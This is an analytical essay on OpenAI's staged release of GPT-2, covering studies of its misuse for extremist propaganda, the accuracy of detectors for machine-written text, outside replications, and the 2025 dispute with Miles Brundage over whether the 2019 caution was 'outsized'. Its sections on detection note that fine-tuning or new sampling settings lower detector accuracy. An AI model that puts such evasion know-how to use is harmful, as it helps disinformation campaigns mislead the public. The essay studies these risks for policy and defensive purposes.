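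They thought an extremist group might use GPT-2 to write material to win recruits or to flood ordinary online conversations with its views. In the second case, the quality of the argument hardly matters as long as a comment roughly fits the discussion and takes the group's side. GPT-2's tendency to get facts wrong is therefore less of an obstacle than it would be in a news article.

The researchers read the texts and measured how closely they followed each ideology. One program picked out the words most characteristic of each set of texts, and others grouped the texts by topic. The four versions quickly adopted the vocabulary of their sources, and the topic groups largely matched the ideologies. The researchers concluded that a fine-tuned GPT-2 "can produce substantively consistent text".

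The study shows that the model can imitate an ideology's language, but it provides much less evidence about whether the text would work as propaganda. The four movements use very different words, so a program can tell their texts apart even if they make no argument. Some of the printed samples are barely coherent. One text from the white supremacist version attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because a source had set out its opponents' arguments in order to refute them. Solaiman and colleagues also cite the centre as saying that fine-tuning on narrow material tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but the centre's own report lists a survey of readers only as future work.

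When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that the centre had found that extremist groups "can use GPT-2 for misuse". That is fair if "can" means that the method works. Researchers had fine-tuned the model, and the study gave no evidence that extremists had done so.

### Could software recognise the text?

Believable articles and synthetic propaganda would be less of a worry if platforms could reliably spot machine-written text. In May, OpenAI published its first detector, a simple program that learned which patterns of words and word pairs distinguished GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. Half the test texts came from GPT-2, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The program was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 percent for the full one.

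Those figures apply when GPT-2 could draw each word from its whole vocabulary. When OpenAI limited each choice to the 40 most probable words, detection accuracy rose to 97 percent for the smallest model and 93 percent for the full one. This is probably because human writers use surprising words more often than a program confined to probable ones. But in another study that Solaiman and colleagues describe, people found text from the limited vocabulary harder to recognise as machine-written. A forger who chooses the setting that best fools readers may therefore make the text easier for software to detect.

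The detector that OpenAI published in November was much stronger. It was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. In balanced tests on passages of roughly 350 words, it recognised the full model's output with about 95 percent accuracy. Accuracy was nearer 90 percent on passages of about 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

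The detector's accuracy also depended on the text used to train it. A version trained only on text in which GPT-2 chose each word from the 40 most probable options was right about 99 percent of the time on similar text, but did no better than chance when GPT-2 chose from its whole vocabulary. OpenAI largely solved this by training the detector on text from a more varied method of choosing words. Accuracy then stayed at roughly 94 to 97 percent for every model size and setting it tested. But someone trying to evade detection can use a new setting or fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of another of its detection methods fell from about 84 to 76 percent.

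### Why 95 percent is not enough

OpenAI wrote in August that a detector in real use would probably have to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If synthetic posts are rare, a less accurate detector could flag more human posts than synthetic ones. Suppose a platform carries a million posts and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the synthetic posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones.

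| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

In general, if a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds and s is the share of posts that are synthetic, then

share of flagged posts that are synthetic = a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·(1 − s))

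When half the texts are synthetic, as in OpenAI's tests, a detector that is 95 percent accurate is right in 95 percent of its flags. If only 1 percent of posts are synthetic, about five out of six flags are wrong, and a platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly be deleting posts written by people. The 1 percent figure is an assumption, but the share of wrong flags rises as synthetic posts become rarer.

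The Middlebury researchers tried the detector for Grover, the Allen Institute's model, on their extremist texts. It missed most of the fine-tuned output but almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated. The researchers argued that such a detector could still be useful, because if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a single network, experts would have reason to suspect that a language model was being used.

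Their argument is sound as long as the detector flags human posts much less often than synthetic ones. A detector that flags 2 percent of synthetic posts and 0.1 percent of human ones would flag about twenty of every thousand synthetic posts and one of every thousand human posts. It would be useless for judging a single post but quite informative about an account with many posts. If it also flagged 2 percent of human posts, its flags would not help distinguish the two, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured rather than described as "almost never." The Middlebury test was small, and the researchers still thought that detecting fake extremist text in real time was unrealistic.

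People can also help detect generated text. Solaiman and colleagues report that untrained readers' accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent when they used a tool that highlights how predictable each word is. In the study of limited vocabularies, paid online workers did no better than chance, while students who had first gone through examples as a group did much better. These results are encouraging for classrooms and newsrooms, but no platform can have people read every post.

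OpenAI concluded that platforms should examine data about a post as well as its text, such as how quickly someone wrote it, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Platforms already use such data to find disinformation campaigns run by people, and the method works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. OpenAI found this somewhat reassuring, because a campaign needs accounts and networks as well as text. After GPT-3 arrived, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* likewise advised focusing on fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of authorship.

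Detection was also an argument for releasing the full model. Vanya Cohen, who had helped build a copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review in August that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators, because such models were the best available tools for identifying their own text. Grover's developers argued similarly. OpenAI's results support only part of this argument. Training on the largest model's output improved detectors, but researchers already had samples of that output, and RoBERTa was consistently a better detector than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size.

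### Which findings favoured release?

The small gain in credibility and the lack of visible misuse favoured release. Solaiman and colleagues also pointed to harmless uses people had already found for the smaller models, including poetry, games and chatbots. They tested the two largest models for gender, racial and religious bias and found no statistically significant differences between the two models.

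The fine-tuning study and the detection results were reasons for caution. The Cornell surveys gave reasons for both caution and release, since people believed much of what GPT-2 wrote, but the full model's text was only slightly more believable than the previous model's.

The concerns about fine-tuning and detection applied almost as much to the models already public. By November, anyone could fine-tune the 774-million-parameter model. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which the smallest model, public since February, wrote convincing fake reviews after fine-tuning. Text from larger models was somewhat harder to detect, but with OpenAI's best detector the difference between the two largest was slight.

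None of the Cornell, Middlebury or detection studies measured how much time or money GPT-2 would save someone running a disinformation campaign, although OpenAI had warned in February about lower costs. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that key considerations in comparing the risks of different models were how much time and expertise it takes to produce text of a given quality with and without a model. They said it was still unclear how to make such a comparison.

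## Did holding GPT-2 back matter when others could rebuild it?

Withholding a model only hinders a propagandist who has nothing equally good to use instead. If somebody else publishes an equivalent, the delay prevents only the harm that people would have done with the model before then. Suppose abusers would do harm at a rate of h per month with the full GPT-2, and at a rate of h′ with the best model they can otherwise get. Holding the full model back for T months then prevents

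harm prevented = (h − h′) · T

OpenAI's own releases in May and August probably raised h′, because each gave abusers a better substitute. Once anyone publishes a model as good as the full GPT-2, h′ equals h and further delay prevents nothing. Withholding the model delays a government that can train its own only for as long as training takes, but a spammer who can only download one has to wait for the first public copy.

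Seven outside groups worked on models of this kind in 2019:

| Month | Group and model | Largest version (parameters) | What the group published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Hugging Face, a language-software company | Not stated | A chatbot built on GPT-2, but not its large model |
| May and June | University of Washington and Allen Institute, Grover | 1.5 billion | Smaller versions for everyone, the largest for approved researchers |
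| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | 1.5 billion | A model slightly larger than OpenAI's second one, but not the largest |
| August | AI21 Labs, a start-up, HAIM | Not stated | A 345-million version only |
| August | Nvidia, the chip maker | 8.3 billion | Apparently not the trained model |
| August | Brown University, OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | The full weights |
| September | Salesforce, a business-software company, CTRL | 1.63 billion | The full weights |

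### How hard was it to copy?

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students behind the Brown copy, had no previous experience of language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about 50,000 dollars, the estimated value of cloud computing that Google had given them. They adapted Grover's publicly released code and collected their own web pages by following Reddit links, as OpenAI had done. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts they tested.

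The Brown researchers gave two reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2. Other people could do the same work, so keeping the copy private would protect little, and publishing it would help research on detection. They also thought that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had hoped only to limit how many others could replicate it at first. But the Brown copy showed that replication took little enough money and skill for a great many organisations to do it.

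The students also split text into tokens with the program OpenAI had released with its small models. They used the technical paper as a guide to what to build, since OpenAI had published the method even though it was releasing the weights in stages.

Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, believed he was the first to rebuild the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that he had spent 200 hours and between 600 and 800 euros on the project. Google gave him access to its specialised chips, called TPUs, for the training itself. He had already published a smaller model, which he said was the largest public version of GPT-2 at the time. He announced that he would release the full-size model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

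Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's. His *Addendum*, written after OpenAI had helped him measure the model, gave its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 and 99 for the previous record. He doubted that its text was as dangerous as that of OpenAI's smallest model. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess some training settings and had let test data mix with the training data.

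Leahy's failure qualifies the claim that anyone could rebuild GPT-2. OpenAI had withheld its training code as well as the weights, and that seems to have kept at least one capable person from building a working copy. The delay would probably have been short, since Leahy believed he had found the faults in his version and that they were easy to fix.

Other groups' costs were of the same order of magnitude as Brown's. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) spent $25,000 training the largest Grover model and $10,000 collecting its data. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they called this "easily achievable by real-world adversaries". Salesforce used 256 TPU cores for about two weeks, which would have cost roughly $26,000 at the price the Grover team paid.

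AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, lists the Brown replication as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is right about states and large companies, but less clear for a small spam business, which would have needed tens of thousands of dollars and someone who could get the training to work. Both student projects ran on computing that Google had donated, which a spammer could not count on, although Leahy was surprised at how few formal qualifications Google had asked of him.

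### Who copied the caution?

The replications show that other people could have published an equivalent model early, but for several months none of them did. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that still nobody had publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2, even though the largest Grover model had existed since May.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, gave OpenAI much of the credit, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that the company had "already influenced others". She cited Hugging Face, Grover, AI21 and Leahy, though the evidence is stronger for some of these four than for others.

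Leahy is the clearest case, because he announced that he would publish his model and then kept it private. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms* calls his original plan deliberate defiance of OpenAI, and says that he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. "Defiance" is a little strong, since he had invited people to argue him out of the plan. By the time he wrote the addendum he also knew that his model was poor, so he gave up little by keeping it private. He insisted that its quality did not affect his main argument, and that publishing even a weak model would undermine his message.

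Grover's developers acknowledged OpenAI's influence, but it is harder to tell whether it made them more or less willing to release their model. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, wrote that their decision to release the largest model to researchers was "in part inspired by" OpenAI's staged release. More than 30 research teams had received the model. Crootof describes the same decision as one against releasing the large model, based in part on OpenAI's argument. Both descriptions fit what the team did, but most of Zellers's reasons favour openness. He thought the danger from current models was limited, because an adversary would still need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message. He also thought that a serious adversary could afford to train something larger than Grover, and that researchers needed the weights to study attacks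 and defences. He shared Gardner's complaint that journalists had seen OpenAI's best model before researchers did.

He was not satisfied with his own team's method either. Checking every applicant took a lot of time. The team had also made up its own rules, so the next group with a larger model might choose quite different ones. He wanted the research community to agree on rules, and suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether to release the trained model.

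AI21 explained that the version of HAIM it released was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". This company, at least, was evidently using other groups' public releases as a limit on its own. This is also a version of the counterfactual argument, since a model no better than those already available adds little to what abusers can do. But such a limit rises whenever any group releases a larger model, and OpenAI raised it to 774 million parameters that same month.

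Accounts of Hugging Face's decision are less precise. OpenAI wrote in August that Hugging Face had decided against releasing "the large GPT-2 model", while Solaiman and colleagues refer to "some of its internal language models". Crootof adds that Hugging Face described how people could misuse its chatbot and suggested ways to recognise misleading chatbots. None of these accounts shows what Hugging Face would have done if OpenAI had published everything in February.

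### Salesforce publishes in full

Salesforce considered the same risks but released its model in September. The model was slightly larger than the full GPT-2, and Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, called it the largest publicly released language model to date. They argued that history had shown "self-moratoriums" to be an inadequate way to govern technologies with many uses, and said they were deliberately taking a different course.

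CTRL was also easier to steer than GPT-2. Its developers labelled each training text with a control code for its source or type, so the model learned to predict the next word from the code as well as the preceding words. A user can choose a code for a horror story or a product review, and add a star rating to the review. OpenAI had to fine-tune GPT-2 to do that. A web address in the style of a news site also works as a code, and CTRL writes an article that fits the topic and date in the address. If Zellers was right that adversaries mainly lacked control over the text, CTRL was more useful to them than a plain copy of GPT-2 would have been.

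Before the release, Keskar and colleagues tried to imagine malicious uses and had experts at the Partnership on AI review their plans. They published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. Solaiman and colleagues report that Salesforce's decision was among the first trials of processes built on the publication-norms project that OpenAI and the Partnership had begun in June. OpenAI's example seems to have affected how Salesforce made its decision, but the company still held nothing back.

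### Influence or coincidence?

A group's decision to keep a model private after February 2019 is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced it, because companies also withhold models that are valuable or that would take a lot of work to publish. Nvidia seems not to have released its 8.3-billion-parameter model, since Salesforce could claim the record for the largest public model a month later with one a fifth of the size, but nothing about this suggests that Nvidia feared misuse. Crootof herself warned that an organisation might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests.

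A stated reason that refers to OpenAI is better evidence of its influence, and Grover and AI21 both give one. Leahy's change of plan after contact with OpenAI is better evidence still. The most useful test would compare what each group published before February with what it published afterwards, but neither OpenAI nor Crootof makes this comparison. Their lists of influenced groups are also not independent. They name the same groups, and Crootof thanks Brundage and Clark for conversations that informed her article.

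OpenAI announced GPT-2 in mid-February and the Brown copy appeared in late August, so people who could only download a model waited a little over six months for a full-size one. OpenAI withheld its own full-size model for another ten weeks, with very little benefit to anyone. If Grover's developers had published their largest model with the others in June, the wait would have been about two months shorter. Leahy's model would hardly have counted as a substitute, so the argument that other developers lengthened the wait by copying OpenAI's caution depends mainly on Grover and on how one reads "in part inspired by".

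Quick replication therefore made the delay nearly worthless against well-funded adversaries and, by the autumn, against others too. In the spring and early summer, though, the delay kept the full model out of reach of less capable abusers. OpenAI also probably changed Leahy's behaviour, and it had some influence on the Grover team and AI21. But this influence didn't last long enough to keep a comparable model off the internet until OpenAI released its own.

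### What OpenAI concluded about coordination

In its August post, OpenAI wrote that "coordination is difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it did not name them or say how good their copies were. OpenAI explained in a footnote that these conversations were awkward because they required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems. It often did not know whom to approach at another organisation, and there was no accepted procedure for discussing unreleased research.

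"Coordination" overstates what happened. Some groups had chosen similar policies and some had talked to OpenAI, but they had not agreed on anything. The Brown students published within eleven days of the post. They had tried several times and failed to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model and its evaluation, while OpenAI had helped Leahy with his measurements.

By November OpenAI was more open about how little it knew. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", and that before announcing GPT-2 they had been unsure whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. OpenAI had therefore delayed the release without knowing how long a delay could be useful. It recommended that laboratories try out ways of communicating with one another, because the effect of one group's decision often depends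 on what others decide. It had also accepted that secrecy could not last once it had described the method.

Even widespread caution may not keep a model private, because a single release is enough to make it public. If n groups can build the model and each independently has a probability q of holding it back over some period, the chance that all of them do so is qⁿ. With six groups that are each 80 percent likely to hold back, that chance is about 26 percent. Real groups' decisions are not fully independent, because they influence one another, as OpenAI hoped they would.

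The number of groups able to rebuild a model also grows as training gets cheaper. In a January 2026 post that Willison quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and that he could now beat its score on a standard set of tests for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

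## What did OpenAI write in 2025, and what did Brundage object to?

In March 2025, more than five years after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI mentioned the model as a piece of history in a document about its current approach to safety. Most of the document describes five principles: learning from the use of its systems, layering several defences, preferring safety methods that improve as models improve, keeping people in control, and sharing responsibility with others. GPT-2 appears in a single sentence of the introduction. Brundage objected to that sentence and the few around it.

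### From sudden AGI to iterative deployment

OpenAI began by describing how its view of AGI had changed. It used to expect a moment when its systems would go from solving "toy problems" to changing the world, which is the discontinuous view. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of gradually more useful systems, which is the continuous view.

According to OpenAI, each view calls for a different way of learning about safety. If AGI arrives in one jump, the systems before it are toys, and watching people use them reveals little about what comes afterwards. OpenAI wrote that in this discontinuous world, practising is "the only thing we can do". It didn't describe what such practice involves, but a fire drill is a fair comparison, since people learn where the exits are even though nothing is burning. On this view, safety lessons come from treating present systems with "outsized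 caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example.

OpenAI said it adopted iterative deployment because, if AGI arrives gradually, the next system will resemble the current one, so a developer can prepare for it by studying how people use the current one. It expected this approach to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people enjoy the benefits of AI. It planned to take the same approach with its newest systems, chain-of-thought models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It concluded that if AGI arrives gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

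OpenAI then applied the distinction to ChatGPT. It called the release a Rorschach test, meaning that people's reactions reflected what they already believed. It wrote that people who expected a jump saw the release as bad for AGI safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

This argument overstates how closely caution follows from one view of AGI and deployment from the other. Someone who expects a sudden jump could still publish every model built before it, reasoning that those models are harmless. They would favor caution only if they also believed that practicing it on early models was worth the drawbacks. Someone who expects gradual progress can still worry that a text generator will fill the internet with spam. A cautious decision about GPT-2 is therefore compatible with either view, so we can't tell from the decision alone which one OpenAI's staff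 held.

OpenAI's phrase "the only thing we can do" is also too strong. A developer who expects a jump can also work on theory and try to prove things about advanced systems before they exist. OpenAI evidently knew this, because later in the statement it contrasted its method with relying on "just theoretical principles" and with working backward from "hypothetical end states".

OpenAI also did not say in the passage when it held the discontinuous view, when it gave that view up, or which of its people had believed it.

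### How critical is "outsized"?

On a generous reading, the sentence about GPT-2 contains no criticism. The discontinuous view recommends more caution than a system's apparent power calls for, as practice for more powerful systems, so the caution will always look excessive next to today's system. The word "apparent" also matters, because a system can be more powerful than it looks, and in February 2019 nobody knew what people outside OpenAI would manage to do with GPT-2. OpenAI described the caution as a source of safety lessons. It did not write that the decision was a mistake, that the model had been harmless or that it regretted the delay.

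OpenAI's 2025 statement was accurate about the reason the company had given in 2019. The February 2019 announcement attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications", and the 2025 statement repeats that phrase. On a generous reading, OpenAI meant that people worried about misuse and gave that worry so much weight because they expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

This reading is harder to sustain in context, because OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of an approach that belongs to a view it has abandoned. If the staged release made sense only as practice for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and OpenAI no longer expects one, then in its current view the release prepared people for the wrong event. The word "outsized" also usually implies criticism. Most readers would probably conclude that OpenAI thought it had overreacted.

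Even if "outsized" was meant as a neutral description rather than a criticism, OpenAI still claimed that it handled GPT-2 as it did because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. That claim about people's reasons in 2019 can be checked against what they wrote and said at the time.

### Two versions of the passage

Mowshowitz quoted the passage at length in his response, and his text differs from the one on OpenAI's page.

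| Part of the passage | OpenAI's page | Mowshowitz's quotation |
|---|---|---|
| How caution relates to practising for AGI | "safety lessons come from" caution | practising "leads to" caution |
| How much caution | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" | "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" |
| What OpenAI did with GPT-2 | "initially didn't release the model" | "didn't release the model" |

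Brundage probably didn't misquote the document, because his quotations also differ from OpenAI's page in places that have nothing to do with GPT-2. For instance, OpenAI's page has "increasing social tensions and inequality", where he quotes "social tensions, disparities and inequality". People don't usually make changes like that when copying a passage, so there were most likely two editions. It is unclear which came first. The "outsized" wording dates from 7 March 2025 at the latest, when Nolan quoted it, and it was still on OpenAI's page in June 2026.

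These small differences in wording affect the dispute. Without "initially", a reader could think that OpenAI never released GPT-2. Even with it, the sentence leaves out the smaller model that OpenAI published on the same day and every step between February and November. "Disproportionate" is harder to read neutrally than "outsized", which can describe something deliberately large. The verbs matter most, because saying that safety lessons "come from" caution presents caution as a method, while saying that practising "leads to" caution makes it look like a side effect, and perhaps an unfortunate one.

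The generous reading therefore fits the text on OpenAI's page much better than the version Mowshowitz quoted. Brundage may have been responding to that harsher version, which would make his tone more understandable, even if it might seem excessive.

### Caution in the rest of the statement

OpenAI was much more cautious outside the introduction. It wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that it tries to develop protections even for risks that are far from deployment and not yet causing harm. It tests models in secure environments with restricted capabilities to study dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen in the real world.

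OpenAI also qualified its case for learning from the current system. It wrote that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems". If the next model may differ in ways that matter for safety, a developer can't rely on having learned what it needs from the last one. Although OpenAI saw progress as gradual, it expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world afterwards would probably differ from today's more than today's does from that of the 1500s.

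The statement also allows for limited release. If a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI may deploy it only in constrained environments, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model has developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI also wrote that before sharing the weights of increasingly capable models, developers should consider how a malicious party could modify them, including by fine-tuning. Some of this resembles OpenAI's 2019 contracts with its partners and the Middlebury fine-tuning study, but OpenAI presented these as measures for the future and did not connect them with GPT-2.

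OpenAI set no threshold in the statement for permanently withholding a model. It promised to work hard to reduce unacceptable risks "so that the benefits of the model can be realized". For hard trade-offs, it referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate document on how it evaluates models before deployment.

### Brundage's objections

Brundage responded on the social network X, and Nolan quoted him. He praised the "bulk" of the statement but complained that OpenAI had rewritten the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". Some of his supporting claims are factual and others are judgements, and they are not equally strong.

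Brundage wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. Given how the staged release worked, the claim about foreshadowing is fairly modest, but the claim of complete consistency is much bolder. It implies that OpenAI's old and new approaches did not differ, so it depends on whether withholding a model can be part of iterative deployment. It also has to be true of the February announcement, in which OpenAI had not said that any larger version would follow.

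Brundage added that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. This is accurate from May onwards, when OpenAI published its reasoning or findings with each new model. In February it had no earlier step to learn from, so it could share only its worries and reasons. The 2025 statement mentions none of these intermediate steps, and this omission is the strongest support for the charge of rewriting history. A reader who learns only that OpenAI "initially didn't release the model" will think OpenAI withheld it entirely rather than releasing it in stages.

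Brundage wrote, "Many security experts at the time thanked us for this caution." He named none of them, and outsiders can't easily check private thanks. The claim is plausible, given the mostly friendly reception among people in AI policy, but it is selective, since many machine-learning researchers were not at all grateful. The thanks are evidence that some informed people found the caution sensible at the time, but they don't show that those people were right.

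Brundage contradicts OpenAI most directly on motive. He asked what part of the approach was "motivated by or premised on" a discontinuous view of AGI, and answered, "None of it." A decision is premised on a belief if the argument for it fails without that belief. His denial is well supported on this point, since people can worry about fake reviews without any theory of AGI. Whether the belief motivated anyone is harder to say, because people can be moved by expectations they leave out of their official reasons. Brundage can speak with authority about his own motives, but less so about his colleagues'. A weaker form of OpenAI's claim could still be true if some of them took misuse more seriously because they expected AGI to come suddenly.

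Brundage also defended OpenAI's caution as reasonable given the information available at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The absence of a disaster after November 2019 doesn't by itself show that the caution was excessive, just as getting home without an accident doesn't show that a driver was wrong to wear a seat belt.

OpenAI's own wording supports using the ex ante test, because a system's apparent power is the power it seems to have at the time. To show that its caution was outsized by that standard, OpenAI would have needed evidence that GPT-2 looked weak in February 2019, and it offered none in the statement.

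### The burden of proof

Brundage's last objection was that he felt OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on people who raise concerns. Unless they had overwhelming evidence, the rule seemed to be "just keep shipping", a mentality he called very dangerous for advanced AI.

A burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer has tested a new model and still can't tell whether it will cause serious harm. The developer waits if it must first show that the model is safe enough, but releases the model if the people who are worried must first show that it is dangerous. The evidence is usually inconclusive for a new kind of system, as it was for GPT-2 in February 2019.

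OpenAI stated no such rule, but its argument does lead toward the one Brundage described. A company ordinarily weighs the benefits of a release against the risks, and safety is a reason to wait. If deployment improves safety, safety becomes a reason to release, and anyone who proposes a delay has to explain why the lessons from deployment should come later. The GPT-2 example strengthens this effect because readers know that no catastrophe followed its release.

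The objection fails as a description of the whole statement, though. A company that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would be unlikely to write that it wants to act before risks materialise. Brundage limited his remark to "this section", which makes it easier to defend. The introduction is in tension with the later principles, and he feared that people would remember the introduction.

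Brundage also said that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would ask what it hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way". He hinted at a motive but gave no evidence of one.

### What journalists added

Readers may remember some claims that came from the coverage rather than from OpenAI. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had "essentially argued" that some of its former critics were right and that its worries about misuse had been overblown and unnecessary. This is her inference, and OpenAI's wording makes it understandable, but OpenAI mentioned no critics and did not call the worries unnecessary.

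Nolan also wrote that OpenAI traced part of the excess to safety researchers and policy staff who assumed that AGI would emerge suddenly. OpenAI wrote only "we". This matters because Brundage belonged to the policy staff, so Nolan's version had the company blaming his group when it was describing a belief it had once held as an organisation.

A few smaller points in her article need correcting. OpenAI had been writing about the lessons of deployment for years, so iterative deployment was not a new idea introduced by the statement, as she claimed. OpenAI did say it might limit some models to trusted users, though she was right that the statement did not mention "staged deployment", in which a small group tries a model before a larger group does. And OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 model on the first day, not "eventually", as she wrote of the partial version.

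The Decoder got that last point right. It also stayed closer to OpenAI's text when it reported that the company attributed its "outsized caution" to a belief in sudden AGI. But it presented the change of view as recent, which OpenAI had not claimed, and it referred to Brundage's security experts as safety experts. Security experts study how people attack computer systems, so they were the more relevant judges of a decision about misuse. The Decoder also remarked that learning from products in use suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though the policy may still be sound.

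### Other reactions

Nolan asked three outsiders about the statement. She quotes them on OpenAI's current approach to safety, not on what happened in 2019, so their comments are not evidence for Brundage's version of events.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought OpenAI was distancing itself from theory and found it strange to rely less on one of the available tools. He overstated this a little, since OpenAI had rejected relying on theory alone and had said that future AI might help with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended.

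Trager's other argument is harder to answer. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems often and changes little between them, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could be very different from what it had deployed before. Because the company releases only some of what it builds, progress may be smooth in the laboratory while the public sees large jumps. The continuous view of AGI is about the whole series of systems, but how much a developer can learn from one release about the next depends on how similar the two are. OpenAI partly acknowledged this problem when it called lessons from earlier models "not definitive", but left it out of its introduction.

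Brundage suspected that OpenAI was preparing to justify future actions that would not meet its past safety standards. He also said that it had not made the case that the new standards were better. The second complaint is well founded for GPT-2, since OpenAI said the two approaches differed but did not compare their results.

Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. He warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His warning applies to any method that relies on lessons from real use, because some problems will appear only after they have affected somebody. Calling the approach reckless leaves out the testing that OpenAI says it does before deployment. Chaudhry also saw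 the statement as part of a wider effort to minimise government oversight. He may have had other evidence, but in the statement OpenAI supported government expertise on AI safety and what it called common-sense rules.

Gary Marcus told Nolan that the statement felt like "marketing" and gave OpenAI an excuse to release systems without first testing them properly in isolation. A year later he described the withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity exercise too. On his account, OpenAI was advertising both when it held a model back and when it argued for releasing models. That is possible, but his criticism doesn't support Brundage, who thought the original caution had been sincere and sensible.

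Mowshowitz, who engaged most closely with the argument, thought the statement was mostly very good. He agreed that making models available was beneficial on balance, for the time being and with proper precautions. He objected to three assumptions: that AI will remain a mere tool, that economic life will keep its familiar shape, and that progress will bring no abrupt changes. Against the third, he argued that GPT-2 was itself an abrupt change in what AI could do, and he listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and several later OpenAI systems as plausible further cases. He worried most about a change that makes existing safety methods stop working just as the models become more dangerous.

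He feared that people would remember GPT-2 as the time OpenAI looked silly, and would learn from it to wait for visible harm. AI was improving exponentially, he argued, so a developer that refuses to respond "too early" will inevitably respond too late. The arithmetic is simple. If a capability doubles every D months and a precaution takes L months to put in place, then by the time the precaution works the capability has grown by a factor of

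2^(L/D)

If a capability doubles every six months and preparation takes a year, a developer that starts preparing when the danger becomes noticeable won't be ready until the capability has quadrupled. The formula supports starting early, but developers can't use it to tell which dangers are real, and one that prepared for every imaginable danger would release nothing. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment was good only if the developer also used it to work out when to stop.

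He also disputed the Rorschach comparison. He wrote that ChatGPT mainly set off a rush of use and investment in language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Disagreement about whether those effects were good has little to do with whether AGI arrives suddenly. A release also sets a precedent for other developers and may help them copy the model. If he is right, OpenAI was too quick to classify its critics by their view of AGI, and it may have made the same mistake with its own 2019 staff.

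OpenAI ended the statement by asking for feedback, especially from people who might disagree with it. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune, the magazine Nolan writes for, and Brundage declined to add to what he had posted. Altman gave a different account of GPT-2 in April 2026, but OpenAI's page still had the "outsized caution" passage two months later.

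## Did the 2019 caution rest on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly?

OpenAI and Brundage contradict each other most directly on why OpenAI held GPT-2 back. OpenAI could have had three easily confused motives. It may have wanted to prevent misuse of GPT-2 itself. It may have wanted to give developers some practice in handling a risky model before a really dangerous one existed. Or it may have expected AGI to arrive in one jump, and taken extra care over GPT-2 for that reason.

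In its 2025 statement, OpenAI named misuse as its concern but also presented its decision about GPT-2 as practice for "the AGI moment", which it had expected to come in a jump. A company can have all three motives at once. When Brundage answered "None of it", he was denying only that the expectation of a jump had played a part. He could still have agreed that OpenAI was practising for AGI.

### Misuse of GPT-2 itself

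In 2019, OpenAI cited misuse first and most often as the reason for its caution. Besides listing fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, OpenAI wrote in February that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It pointed out that malicious groups, some of them political, were already using automated tools and fake accounts to frighten people out of online discussions. A good text generator could make such campaigns cheaper.

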